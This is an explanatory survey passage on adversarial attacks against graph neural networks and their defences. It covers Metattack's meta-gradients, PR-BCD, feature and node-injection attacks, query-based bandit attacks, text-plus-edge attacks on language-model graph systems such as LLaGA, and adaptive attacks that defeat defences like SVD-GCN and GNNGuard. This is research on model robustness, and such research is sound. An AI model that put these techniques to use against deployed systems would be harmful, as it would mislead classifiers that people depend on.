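Metattack is a poisoning attack in which the attacker knows the graph, the features and the training labels but not the victim model. The attacker therefore uses the same linear surrogate as in Nettack, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$. Nettack trains $W$ once and then holds it fixed, while Metattack also calculates how changing each edge would alter $W$.

To lower accuracy across a whole graph, Zügner and Günnemann treat the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that affects training but isn't adjusted by it. Developers sometimes tune a hyperparameter by differentiating the final loss with respect to it, through every step of training. The attacker differentiates the loss with respect to the adjacency matrix in the same way, but changes the matrix to increase the loss.

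Suppose training takes $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, from the weights $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$, and let $\mathcal L$ be the loss that the attacker wants to raise. The effect of the adjacency entry $a_{uv}$ on this loss is

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{da_{uv}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a_{uv}}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{da_{uv}},\qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{da_{uv}}=\frac{d\theta_t}{da_{uv}}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{da_{uv}}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t;A).$$

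The term $\partial\mathcal L/\partial a_{uv}$ is the edge's effect on the messages that nodes exchange, with the weights held fixed. The other term is the edge's effect on the weights, which the attacker computes by following the second formula through all $T$ steps. The sum is called the meta-gradient.

A toy model with a single weight $w$ shows why the effect on the weights matters. A node's score is $w$ times the sum of its own feature and its neighbours' features. The only training node has the feature 1 and should score 1. Starting from $w=0$, one gradient step with learning rate 0.5 on the loss $\tfrac12(1-\text{score})^2$ gives $w=0.5$, so a distant test node with the feature 1 scores 0.5. If the attacker links the training node to a node with the feature −0.8, the sum at the training node drops to 0.2, the same step gives $w=0.1$, and the test node's score falls to 0.1. No message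 passes along the new edge to the test node, so an attacker who held $w$ fixed would have computed an effect of zero.

The attacker wants to raise the loss on the test nodes but does not have their labels. One option is to raise the loss on the training nodes and hope that the loss on the test nodes rises too. The other is to use the surrogate's predictions as labels for the unlabelled nodes and raise the loss on those nodes. With the second option, the attack runs as follows.

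1. The attacker trains the surrogate on the clean graph and records its predicted labels.
2. The attacker trains the surrogate again from random weights on the current graph, for 100 steps, and computes the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
3. Each pair receives the score $(1-2a_{uv})\,d\mathcal L/da_{uv}$. The factor in brackets is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, because removing an edge lowers its entry.
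4. The attacker adds or removes the edge with the highest score, provided that the change passes Nettack's test on the degree distribution and leaves no node without links.
5. The attacker returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Recomputing the meta-gradient after every change keeps the estimates current but takes a lot of memory, because the attacker has to store one gradient entry for every pair of nodes and the weights from all 100 training steps. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit for an ordinary graphics card at about 20,000 nodes.

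### What five per cent of the edges can do

Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10 per cent of the nodes, attacked five random splits of each graph and trained every victim model ten times per attack. A budget of 5 per cent of the edges allowed 399 changes on Cora-ML, 187 on Citeseer and 835 on Polblogs. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a GCN trained on the altered graph. DICE is a simple comparison attack that uses the true labels of all nodes to remove random edges within classes and add random edges between them.

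| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 71.5 | 93.6 |
| DICE | 82.0 | 71.1 | 88.8 |
| Gradient with the weights held fixed | 82.8 | 71.7 | 92.2 |
| Nettack on random targets | – | 68.1 | – |
| Metattack with training labels | 78.0 | 69.7 | 83.7 |
| Metattack with predicted labels | 75.5 | 65.4 | 77.5 |

As in the toy model, ignoring the effect on the weights removed nearly all of the attack's power. Metattack with predicted labels was the strongest attack in every column, but its effect depends heavily on the budget. With a budget of 1 per cent of the edges, the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML was 83.0 per cent, almost the same as with no attack. With 10 per cent, it was 65.5 per cent.

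On Citeseer, the GCN trained on the attacked graph did worse than logistic regression that used only the documents' words and ignored the citations. A classifier built on DeepWalk, which uses only the edges, did worst of all. On Polblogs, which has two classes, the DeepWalk classifier's error rose from 5 to 59 per cent, higher than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Zügner and Günnemann also measured the harm to the weights separately from the harm to the messages, using Cora-ML with 25 per cent of its edges changed. A model with weights learned from the clean graph scored 85 per cent on the clean graph and 83 per cent on the attacked one. Weights learned from the attacked graph gave only 52 per cent, even on the clean graph. Almost all the damage therefore happened in training. Keeping the weights learned before the attack would have protected this model, though only against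 an attack designed for poisoning.

About 80 per cent of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were additions, and most of these joined nodes of different classes. Such edges weaken homophily, but that doesn't explain the result, since DICE makes only changes that weaken homophily and lowered the GCN's accuracy by just 1.4 percentage points. Zügner and Günnemann found that the added edges were slightly more likely to join distant nodes with few links, but were hard to distinguish from genuine edges by the measures they tried. They didn't establish why these edges are so harmful.

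The attack was also weaker when the attacker saw less of the graph. With access to a subgraph of 30 per cent of the nodes and a budget of 10 per cent, it reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 78.8 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent when the attacker saw the whole graph.

### Fractional edges

Metattack changes one edge at a time and never reconsiders a choice. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) adjust all possible changes together. They give every pair of nodes a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means the attacker adds the missing edge or removes the existing one. Values in between stand for fractional edges. Real graphs don't have these, but a GCN can still compute with them, so the attacker can use projected gradient descent, as in attacks on images.

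Each step moves the vector $s$ in the direction that raises the model's loss. If the entries then add up to more than the budget $\Delta$, a projection returns $s$ to the nearest permitted point. Xu and colleagues show that this point has a simple form,

$$s_i \leftarrow \min\{1,\max\{0,\,s_i-\mu\}\},$$

with one number $\mu$ for all entries, chosen so that the results add up to $\Delta$. Suppose the budget is 2 and a step has produced the values 1.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The right $\mu$ is 0.25, and the projected values are 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Weak candidates drop out, and strong ones share the budget.

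After 200 steps, the attacker has to turn the fractions into whole edge changes. Xu and colleagues treat each $s_i$ as a probability and draw 20 random sets of changes. They discard any set that exceeds the budget and keep the one that causes the most errors. In the example, the first change is always in the set, the second is in it 65 per cent of the time and the third 35 per cent. All three come up together in about 23 per cent of draws and exceed the budget.

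On Cora, with 5 per cent of the edges changed and the weights of the GCN held fixed, this attack reduced accuracy from 81.8 to 72.0 per cent. A greedy gradient attack reduced it to 74.8 per cent and Metattack to 77.3, though Metattack was at a disadvantage because it is designed for models trained on the altered graph. To attack such models, Xu and colleagues alternated between changing edges and retraining the model. Accuracy on Cora after retraining was 69.2 per cent for their attack and 70.4 for Metattack, while on Citeseer Metattack was more effective by 0.1 percentage points. They caution that their retrained weights may not have been the best available, which would exaggerate the damage. The same optimisation can also be used for defence. A GCN that Xu and colleagues trained against such changes kept 78.0 per cent accuracy on Cora under an attack of the same size.

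An attacker could use the same method against link prediction, where a model scores pairs of nodes by how likely they are to be linked, for instance to suggest contacts on a social network. The attacker would replace the loss over nodes with the score of a chosen pair and search for changes to other edges that raise that score.

### Searching random blocks of the adjacency matrix

Projected gradient descent needs a number for every pair of nodes. For the arXiv citation graph, which has 169,000 nodes, the full adjacency matrix takes 115 gigabytes. For Products, a graph of 2.4 million products, it would take 24 terabytes. A list of the existing edges in Products takes only about 2.5 gigabytes, so nearly all of the full matrix would store pairs of nodes with no edge between them.

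Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, solve this with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD). The attacker draws a random block of $b$ node pairs and treats the value of every other pair as zero. After each gradient step and projection on this block, the attacker keeps the pairs with the largest positive values, up to half the block, and replaces the rest with new random pairs. Later, the attacker stops replacing pairs, refines the remaining values and rounds them by random draws. The extra memory grows with $b$ rather than with the square of the number of nodes.

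PR-BCD searches one block of possible edges at a time, so on a large graph it never examines most of them. This weakens the attack only slightly when many different edges would do similar harm. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10 per cent of the edges, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7 to 64.5 per cent, and projected gradient descent on the full adjacency matrix reduced it to 66.2 per cent. On larger graphs, block size mattered more, but a longer search could make up for a smaller block.

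Geisler and colleagues also found that attackers had been maximizing an unsuitable loss, usually the cross-entropy on which the model was trained. Let $m$ be a node's margin before the softmax, in a problem with two classes. The cross-entropy rises at the rate $1/(1+e^m)$ as the margin falls, which is 0.5 for a node on the boundary ($m=0$) and 0.95 for one that is already badly misclassified ($m=-3$). The attacker therefore uses much of the budget on nodes that are already misclassified, and the loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. Geisler and colleagues instead maximize $\tanh(-m)$, whose rate of change is 1 on the boundary and about 0.01 at a margin of 3 or −3, so the budget goes to predictions that are close to changing. On Pubmed, a better-chosen loss doubled the fall in accuracy that a greedy gradient attack caused. Some of the robustness in earlier experiments may therefore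 have come from a poor choice of loss.

Geisler and colleagues used these tools to attack the whole Products graph. Changing about 2 per cent of its edges pushed a GCN's accuracy below 60 per cent, roughly that of a model that ignores the edges. By this measure, large graphs are no safer than small ones. But 2 per cent of Products is more than a million edges, and the attacker knew the model's weights, so the result describes the worst case and is little guide to what an outsider could do.

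*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) adapts the method for poisoning as well as evasion. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts it to graphs in which two accounts can share many transactions. In each round, the attacker works with a random block of transactions and, for each transaction, a random subset of the accounts.

### Changing the features of a few nodes

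An attacker may be unable to change a graph's edges but still control a few accounts and what they post. In *GAIM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) study an evasion attack in which the attacker alters some features of a small set of nodes and relies on message passing to mislead the nodes around them. The attacker sees neither the victim model's weights nor its predictions. Yang and colleagues call the attack black-box, but it is grey-box under Jin and colleagues' definitions because the attacker trains a surrogate model on the target graph, which requires labels.

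The surrogate is again a GCN without the ReLU, so each change to a feature of node $i$ adds separately to the lead of another class $c$ over the current class at a nearby node $j$, as in Nettack's word scores. The attacker sets a feature to its maximum if raising it increases this lead, or to its minimum if lowering it does, and keeps only the changes that add most. If these changes put $c$ ahead, attacking node $i$ can change the predicted class of node $j$.

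The influence of $i$ is the largest number of nearby nodes that it can push into the same class. Yang and colleagues require a common class because changes that pull neighbours towards different classes could cancel out. The attacker picks the nodes with the greatest influence, counting each neighbour only once. It then changes each chosen node in the way that works against the most neighbours.

In the main experiments, the attacker could change 2 per cent of the features of 1 per cent of the nodes, but could not choose any of the 10 per cent of nodes with the most links. On Cora, that means about 25 documents and 28 words in each. The attack reduced a GCN's accuracy from 86.3 to 67.6 per cent. The best comparison attack, which picked the permitted nodes with the most links, reduced it to 80.0 per cent.

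Most of this advantage came from tailoring the word changes to each node. The comparison attacks all applied the same feature changes to every node they chose. When Yang and colleagues did this with the nodes that GAIM selects, accuracy fell only to 77.7 per cent. An older method was stronger than GAIM against a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It reduced accuracy on Cora to 52.7 per cent, compared with 61.2 per cent for GAIM.

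On Reddit, a graph of 233,000 nodes, changing 0.1 per cent of the nodes lowered a GCN's accuracy from 94.1 to 73.1 per cent. Reddit's node features are numbers without a natural range, and the attacker could set any of them to the most extreme value in the data, which Yang and colleagues suggest explains the large effect. Someone who inspected the changed nodes might well notice such values.

### Adding new nodes

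In node injection, the attacker leaves all existing nodes and the edges between them alone. The new nodes add rows and columns to the adjacency matrix and rows to the feature matrix:

$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}A & B\\ B^\top & C\end{pmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{pmatrix}X\\ X_{\text{new}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker chooses the links $B$ between new and existing nodes, the links $C$ among the new nodes, and the new nodes' features $X_{\text{new}}$. The budget limits the number of new nodes and usually the number of links each may have.

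A GCN's degree weights make this attack easier. In the earlier example, the target's four genuine neighbours had a total weight of 1.33, and the attacker needed three false edges to existing nodes that already had one link each. A new node linked only to the target has $\tilde d=2$ and a weight of $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71, so two new nodes are enough, with a total of 1.41. The attacker can also give the new nodes features that point more strongly to the wrong class than those of any genuine node.

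Those features have to correspond to something that could exist. On a graph of documents or social media posts, an attacker can publish a text but can't directly insert the vector that a model computes from it. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) therefore uses language models to carry out injection attacks at the text level. This requirement may weaken the attack. In the comparison on Cora in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), an injection attack of this type, WTGIA, lowered the accuracy of a GCN only from 85.5 to 83.9 per cent. However, injecting nodes and rewiring existing ones use different budgets, so the small effect doesn't show that injection is the weaker method.

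### Choosing edges by querying the model

Some attackers can only query a model and see its outputs. In Dai and colleagues' attack, the attacker learned from predicted labels. In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2022) assume that the attacker also sees the score of each class and uses a bandit algorithm to decide what to try next. The attack targets one node at a time, so lowering accuracy across the whole graph would require a separate search for every node.

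Each arm is a set of edges to add or remove at the target node. The attacker receives the target's classification margin as a loss, and a lower margin is better. There are far too many such sets for an algorithm like UCB1, which begins by trying every arm once. Wang and colleagues again work with a vector of fractional changes, $v$, which starts at zero. In each round the attacker

- draws a random direction $u$ of length 1 and moves a small distance $\delta$ from $v$ to $v+\delta u$,
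- makes the changes that correspond to the largest entries, up to the permitted number,
- queries the model with the altered graph and computes the margin $L$,
- takes $\frac{N}{\delta}L\,u$ as an estimate of the gradient, where $N$ is the number of nodes, and moves $v$ the opposite way, followed by a projection onto the budget.

The case where $v$ has a single entry shows why one query can stand in for a gradient. In that case $u$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average estimate is $[L(v+\delta)-L(v-\delta)]/2\delta$, the standard approximation to a slope. Any one estimate is very noisy. In the first round $v$ is zero, so the attacker tries a random set of changes.

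Wang and colleagues state a bound on the regret, the total by which the margins of the sets tried exceed those of the best set $s^*$:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(s_t)\Big]-T\,L(s^*)=O\big(\sqrt N\,T^{3/4}\big).$$

Up to a constant, dividing the bound by the number of queries $T$ gives $\sqrt N/T^{1/4}$, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. But the margin is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't vary by more than 2. Ignoring constants, the bound is therefore uninformative until $T$ is of the order of $N^2$, which is about seven million queries on Cora. The attacker in the experiments made 50. The proof also assumes a convex loss, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is often not convex, so the evidence for the attack comes from its experiments.

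The experiments used 100 correctly classified targets from each of three citation graphs and were each repeated 30 times. With up to five changes and 50 queries per target, the attack made a GCN misclassify more than 80 per cent of the targets. A version of Dai and colleagues' attack, adjusted to use the same scores, succeeded on at most 80 per cent and needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for similar results. The average document in Cora has only four links, so five changes can replace its entire neighbourhood.

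### Graphs whose nodes carry text

Most benchmark graphs reduce a document to a list of its words. Recent experiments keep the text, so an attacker can change it as well as the edges. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* introduces BadGraph, an attack that changes both. The paper tests it on models that receive the text either as word frequencies or as vectors from a language model, Sentence-BERT. On Cora, the accuracy of a graph neural network called GraphSAGE with Sentence-BERT vectors fell from 86.0 to 39.9 per cent. Changing only the text reduced it to 64.3 per cent and changing only the edges to 70.2, so the combined attack lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate drops. With word frequencies, GraphSAGE fell from 85.0 to 54.7 per cent. Two other architectures also lost more accuracy with Sentence-BERT vectors, the richer representation of the text, than with word frequencies.

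Other systems use a large language model to make the prediction. They convert a node's neighbourhood into vectors, which the language model receives along with the node's text and a list of possible classes. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked several such systems in *TrustGLM*. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two of them on Cora.

| Attack | LLaGA | GraphPrompter |
|---|---|---|
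| None | 87.8 | 67.7 |
| Nettack, run separately for each node | 50.0 | 60.5 |
| PR-BCD, one altered graph for all nodes | 74.9 | 64.9 |
| Replacing words with similar ones | 46.7 | 41.5 |
| Shuffling the list of classes | 87.5 | 53.1 |
| Adding unrelated classes to the list | 87.3 | 60.3 |

A system that uses a language model can still be misled by false edges. LLaGA builds its input from a sample of the node's neighbours, and Nettack lowered its accuracy by 38 percentage points. GraphPrompter lost far less, and on Pubmed its accuracy fell only from 94.4 to 94.1 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues computed the edge changes on a GCN, because repeated queries to a language model are expensive, so a small loss may only mean that the changes transferred badly. The attack that replaced words had an advantage over the edge attacks because it queried the victim itself and used its predicted labels.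 We therefore can't tell from the table whether text or edges are the weaker point.

The budget also matters here because a reader might notice a clumsy edit. *S-GAP* (2026), which also attacks LLaGA, keeps its revisions close to the original text and makes at most two changes to the target's edges.

An attacker can change the list of classes without altering the graph or its texts. GraphPrompter was especially sensitive to this on a graph of Amazon computer products, where adding unrelated classes reduced its accuracy from 78.3 to 20.9 per cent. LLaGA's accuracy fell from 87.4 to 77.7 per cent. The attacker needs access to the operator's instructions to the language model, which someone who only posts reviews or opens accounts would not normally have.

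## Re-tests of the defences and of the attacks on graph models

Most of the experiments above tested attacks on undefended graph neural networks. Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences, and most looked effective in the papers that introduced them. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 defences by how they work, chose seven popular ones and designed a separate attack against each. Most of the seven were no more robust than an ordinary GCN, or only slightly more so. Three years later, Ngo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in which one of the seven, GNNGuard, stopped nearly all attacks that changed a single edge. The results are compatible because the larger comparison left out attacks tailored to each defence.

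### How the defences work

Attacks on a GCN mostly add edges between nodes of different classes. Under homophily, such nodes tend to have less similar features than genuine neighbours, so Jaccard-GCN filters edges by similarity before training. It computes the Jaccard similarity of every pair of linked documents, which is the number of words that occur in both divided by the number that occur in at least one. Two documents of 20 distinct words each that share five words have 35 distinct words between them, so their similarity is 5/35, or 0.14. Jaccard-GCN drops every edge whose similarity is at or below a chosen threshold and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest.

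SVD-GCN cleans the graph without looking at the features. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight $\sigma_k$:

$$A=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top\;\approx\;\sum_{k\le r}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top .$$

The patterns with large weights describe broad structure, such as many documents that cite the same well-known papers. An isolated false edge shows up mainly in patterns with small weights. SVD-GCN keeps only the $r$ patterns with the largest weights, 50 in the experiments of Mujkanovic and colleagues. The idea came from the observation that one attack, Nettack, mostly affects the patterns with small weights.

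Pro-GNN learns a cleaned graph during training. It starts with a copy $S$ of the adjacency matrix, allows fractional edges and alternates between updating the weights of a GCN and updating $S$. Each update of $S$ has four steps.

1. A gradient step lowers
$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta;S,X)+\beta_1\lVert S-A\rVert_F^2+\frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\lVert\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert^2 .$$
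The $\beta_1$ term keeps $S$ close to the original graph, and the $\beta_2$ term makes edges between dissimilar nodes costly.
2. Pro-GNN subtracts a constant from every singular value of $S$ and replaces negative results with zero, which removes weak patterns.
3. It shrinks every entry of $S$ towards zero by another constant, which removes weak edges.
4. It moves any entry outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer limit.

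GNNGuard keeps the original graph as its input and changes how much each neighbour counts. Before every layer it computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of linked nodes, removes edges with a similarity below 0.1 and weights the others by similarity. It also mixes in the previous layer's weights, so that the graph doesn't change abruptly between layers.

Most of the defence's protection comes from the cut-off, so an attacker who gets an edge past it has overcome most of the defence. Suppose a target has four genuine neighbours with a similarity of 0.4 and one false neighbour with a similarity of 0.2. Each genuine neighbour's share of the total similarity is 0.22, and the false one's is 0.11. The published code, as Mujkanovic and colleagues describe it, then takes the exponential of each share, which gives 1.25 and 1.12. Before the usual degree weighting, the false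 neighbour therefore still counts about 90 per cent as much as a genuine one.

The other three defences also change the model or its training. RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution and gives less weight to uncertain features. GRAND randomly blanks the features of some nodes during training and penalises the model if its predictions depend on which nodes were blanked. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median, so a few unusual neighbours have less effect.

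### Attacks designed for each defence

Developers usually tested a new defence with edge changes computed on an undefended GCN, most often by Nettack or Metattack. Such a test shows whether the defence stops an attacker who doesn't know about it. A defence that removes the kind of edge Nettack adds will do well, even if it misses many other harmful edges. Researchers working on image classifiers had found the same problem several years earlier.

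Mujkanovic and colleagues instead gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, its weights and its defence. They chose the seven defences before running any experiments, so they couldn't have picked the ones that happened to fail. They also tuned each defence, and the GCN they compared it with, for accuracy and robustness. For several defences, the developers' recommended settings had given poor protection.

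A working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to find. The attacker only has to limit the search to nodes that share enough words with the target. Word overlap is a poor guide to which edges do harm, because the edges in the successful attacks joined nodes of different classes as often as those in attacks on an undefended GCN.

The attack on SVD-GCN took about three days. Nettack wastes much of its budget there on edges that the low-rank approximation filters out, and the gradients of the singular value decomposition are too unstable to guide a search. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated directly how much of a new edge would survive the filter. With the $r$ strongest patterns, they computed

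$$P=\sum_{k\le r} v_k v_k^\top,\qquad W_{ij}=\tfrac12\,(P_{ii}+P_{jj}),$$

where $P_{jj}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is large if node $j$ plays a large part in the patterns that SVD-GCN keeps. If $\delta A$ is the matrix of edge changes, the filtered version of $A+\delta A$ is roughly the filtered version of $A$ plus $\delta A$ with each entry multiplied by $W_{ij}$. The attacker can calculate gradients from this approximation. The resulting attacks link nodes of very high degree, the opposite of the low-degree partners that work best against a GCN.

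Attacking Pro-GNN required several adjustments at once. Edge changes computed on one trained copy worked only against a model with the same random starting weights, so the attacker used several copies and picked one at random for each gradient step. The attacker also left out the part of training that shrinks the singular values, and started the search from a successful attack on a GCN. In GNNGuard, an edge below the cut-off has no effect on the prediction, so its gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell whether changing it would help. Mujkanovic and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that these edges kept a gradient. The successful attacks on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features and relied more on deleting genuine edges.

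These simplifications applied only to the search. To measure the damage, Mujkanovic and colleagues ran the altered graph through the complete defence.

### What was left of the seven defences

The tests used Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five random splits of each. Attacks on the whole graph could change up to 15 per cent of its edges, before or after training. For attacks on single nodes, each split had 120 targets with between one and 25 edges each, and the attacker could change up to twice as many edges as the target had.

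SVD-GCN failed most clearly. Attacks on the whole Cora-ML graph, with budgets of 2.5 per cent of the edges for poisoning and 5 per cent for evasion, reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24 per cent in one setting and 9 per cent in the other. Random guessing among seven classes would give about 14 per cent. The defence had made the model unusually sensitive to changes around high-degree nodes, which an attacker could exploit.

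To compare defences over many budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against budget and measured the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a model that ignores the edges, since beyond that point it would be better to throw the graph away:

$$\text{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{features}}\big)\,db .$$

Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy under the strongest attack with budget $b$, $a_{\text{features}}$ is the accuracy of the model that ignores the edges, and $b_0$ is the budget at which $c(b_0) = a_{\text{features}}$. The result was then rescaled so that a perfect model scores 100 per cent.

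Across all settings, adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40 per cent on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. The 40 per cent is a reduction in area, not a fall of 40 percentage points in accuracy. For example, the area would shrink by this much if accuracy fell in a straight line and reached $a_{\text{features}}$ at a budget of 6 per cent of the edges instead of 10.

Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN against attacks on the whole graph, and most of the others did about the same. GRAND and the soft median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their developers had reported. The results also depended on the graph. GRAND, for example, did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML.

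The comparison with the GCN probably makes the defences look stronger than they are. Several research groups have refined attacks on GCNs over years, while the attacks on these defences were new and may have more room for improvement.

An attacker may not need to know which defence is in use. Graphs altered to mislead Pro-GNN also did considerable damage to other defences, and Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. The test is only a minimum because in 15 of 16 comparisons, the most effective attack on a defence was the one designed for it. SVD-GCN, for example, would partly pass if the collection contained no graphs from attacks designed for it.

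They also tested one defence, a version of Jaccard-GCN for features that are numbers rather than words, on the much larger arXiv citation graph. It gave some protection against an attack transferred from a GCN, but it was slightly less robust than an undefended GCN against an adaptive attack.

### Means, medians and RUNG

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, later ran an adaptive test on a partly different set of models. They attacked single nodes in Cora-ML and Citeseer after training the models. Of the existing defences, only the soft median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN were clearly more robust than a GCN. As the attack budget grew, the performance of all three fell below that of a model that ignores the edges.

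Hou and colleagues explain both findings by how these models combine the representations of neighbouring nodes. A graph neural network can be seen as choosing a representation for each node that is close to those of its neighbours, with a penalty for every difference. A GCN penalises the squared difference, which leads to a mean. The three more robust models penalise the unsquared difference, or something close to it, which leads to a median or a similar estimate.

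Suppose a node has five genuine neighbours with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker adds neighbours with the value 100. For each kind of penalty, the table shows the value that gives the lowest total.

| Penalty for each difference | No false neighbours | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (mean) | 3 | 30.7 | 46.1 | 55.9 |
| Plain distance (median) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| RUNG's penalty, with $\gamma=20$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100 |

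The median resists much better than the mean, but it still moves with every pair of false neighbours. Under the plain distance, a false neighbour pulls on the estimate with the same force however far away it is, so the effects of many false edges add up. Hou and colleagues' model, RUNG, uses a penalty that stops growing once the difference $y$ reaches a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases} y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y<\gamma,\\[2mm] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

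A neighbour's influence equals the slope of this curve, $1-y/\gamma$, which falls to zero at the threshold and stays at zero beyond it. Rules of this kind cannot help when false neighbours outnumber genuine ones and agree with each other, as in the last column.

RUNG computes its estimate in several rounds. In each round it gives an edge with difference $y$ the weight $\frac{1}{2y}-\frac{1}{2\gamma}$, or zero if $y$ exceeds the threshold $\gamma$, then recalculates the representations. Like GNNGuard, it removes edges between nodes that look too different. An attacker who finds harmful partners with similar representations can still influence the result. Hou and colleagues report that RUNG was much more robust than earlier models and kept its accuracy on clean graphs.

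### Why adversarial training had seemed to fail

For image classifiers, adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up. The developer attacks the model again at every step of training and lets it learn from the altered data. On a graph $G$ with $m$ labelled nodes, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,y_i\big),$$

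where $\mathcal B(G)$ contains every graph that the attacker can make from $G$ within the budget. Xu and colleagues, whose fractional-edge attack appears above, had reported gains from such training, but it never became an established defence for graph models. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found flaws in how researchers had tested the method and in the models they had used.

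The tests are flawed because they use transductive learning, in which the test nodes and their edges are present during training. A model could store the clean graph and use it in place of any graph it receives later, so evasion attacks would have no effect and the model would lose no accuracy. Gosch and colleagues prove that storing the graph in this way is an optimal solution to the training problem in the transductive setting. However, the model would learn nothing from it that helps with new nodes.

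Earlier studies came close to this trick through self-training, in which the developer trains a model on the labelled nodes, uses its predictions as labels for all other nodes and then trains a new model on everything. The predicted labels come from the clean graph, so they carry information about the test nodes from before the attack. Gosch and colleagues trained GCNs on Cora with and without self-training, and with and without adversarial training, and let an attacker change 10 per cent of the edges. Self-training accounted for most of the robustness, and adversarial training without it could make the model less robust.

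They then ran an extreme version of the flawed test, with self-training, a very strong attacker during training and a more flexible model. Accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under severe attacks because the model had learned to ignore the edges and recall the predicted label that went with each document's words.

The repair had three parts. Gosch and colleagues kept the test nodes out of training altogether, so a model could no longer succeed by memorising them. They also replaced the GCN, which always mixes neighbours in the same way, with models that learn how to mix them. One of these, GPRGNN, computes

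$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat A^k H\Big),$$

where $H$ contains class scores that an ordinary neural network has computed from each node's own features. The learned number $\gamma_0$ sets the weight of those scores, and $\gamma_k$ sets the weight of information that has travelled $k$ steps. If adversarial training shows that the nearest neighbours are unreliable, the model can shift weight elsewhere, which a GCN can't do.

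Finally, Gosch and colleagues limited how many edges the attacker could change at each node. Earlier work had limited only the total number of changes. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5 per cent allows hundreds of changes, while the average document has fewer than six links, so an attacker could replace the whole neighbourhood of many nodes. A model trained against such an attacker learns to give too little weight to edges that would be useful in practice. Gosch and colleagues added the per-node limit to the block-wise search of PR-BCD and trained against the resulting attack.

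On Cora-ML, with new test nodes, the repaired method lost about a quarter as much accuracy under attack as standard training did. Gosch and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can match the best defences for graphs, but their result covers only evasion. When the attacker has poisoned the data, the developer has no clean graph to start from, and training a model to be stable around the altered graph could reinforce the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their study partly for this reason.

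### The benchmark of 2026

Ngo and colleagues compared the strength of attacks under the same conditions. They argue that developers had often tested new attacks on a single split of the data, with fixed model settings and targets that were easy to mislead. Their benchmark covers seven attacks, nine defended models and six graphs, with 453,461 training runs in total. Of these, 98,960 tested attacks and the other 354,501 were used to choose the models' settings, as a developer would before using a model in practice.

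The attacker could change between one and five edges for each target. For most graphs, Ngo and colleagues used five random splits with three runs each. Every run had 50 correctly classified targets, ten each with the highest degree, lowest degree, highest margin and lowest margin, and ten chosen at random. They computed the attacks on a GCN or its simplified version, regardless of which model the attacks were meant to mislead.

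One of the seven attacks is a deliberately naive baseline that needs no surrogate model. For each change, it picks at random whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it samples nodes at random and links the target to the sampled node with the highest degree. To remove one, it cuts the target's link to a neighbour whose surroundings have large feature values.

The table shows the percentage of targets that an already trained model misclassified after a single edge change. The fast gradient attack changes the edges with the most favourable gradients.

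| Attack | GCN: Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | GNNGuard: Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 28.1 | 33.7 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 34.5 | 29.6 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
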